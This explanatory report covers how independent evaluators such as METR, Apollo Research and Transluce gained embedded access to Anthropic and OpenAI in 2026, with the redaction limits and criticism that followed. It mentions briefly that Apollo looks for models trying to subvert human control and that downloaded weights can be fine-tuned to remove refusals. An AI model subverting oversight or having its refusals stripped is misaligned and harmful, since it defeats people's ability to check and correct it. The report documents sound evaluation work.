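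Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six researchers got company laptops, office space and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

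In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders can't challenge DeepSeek in this way because it has published no threshold to check its models against.

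METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic gave METR access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers know what METR concluded from this evidence, but have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four assessors:

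- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", with a right to explain its limits publicly.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.
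- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused and will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

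Critics thought OpenAI had broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and their work but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

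For biological, chemical and cyber misuse, the gap between embedded assessors and people with downloaded weights is narrower than it sounds, and in some ways favours the download:

| | Public interface | Downloaded weights | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can fine-tune the model to remove refusals | Rarely | Yes | Only by agreement |
| Can see training records or unreleased models | No | No | Yes, within an agreed scope |
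| Developer can demand redactions | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Others can repeat the test | Until the model changes | Yes | Rarely |

Without asking Moonshot, a laboratory with Kimi K3's weights could train a version that never refuses, test it on virology and publish the results it considered safe to share. But it couldn't find out whether Moonshot had run the same test before release or how the company had interpreted the result. An embedded assessor could find this out, but OpenAI's first four assessments concern alignment and internal safeguards rather than weapons.

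Both companies that let assessors in already published threshold determinations. Among developers that don't publish them, the closest equivalent to this is Concordia AI's testing of V4 Pro through an API, which DeepSeek commissioned.
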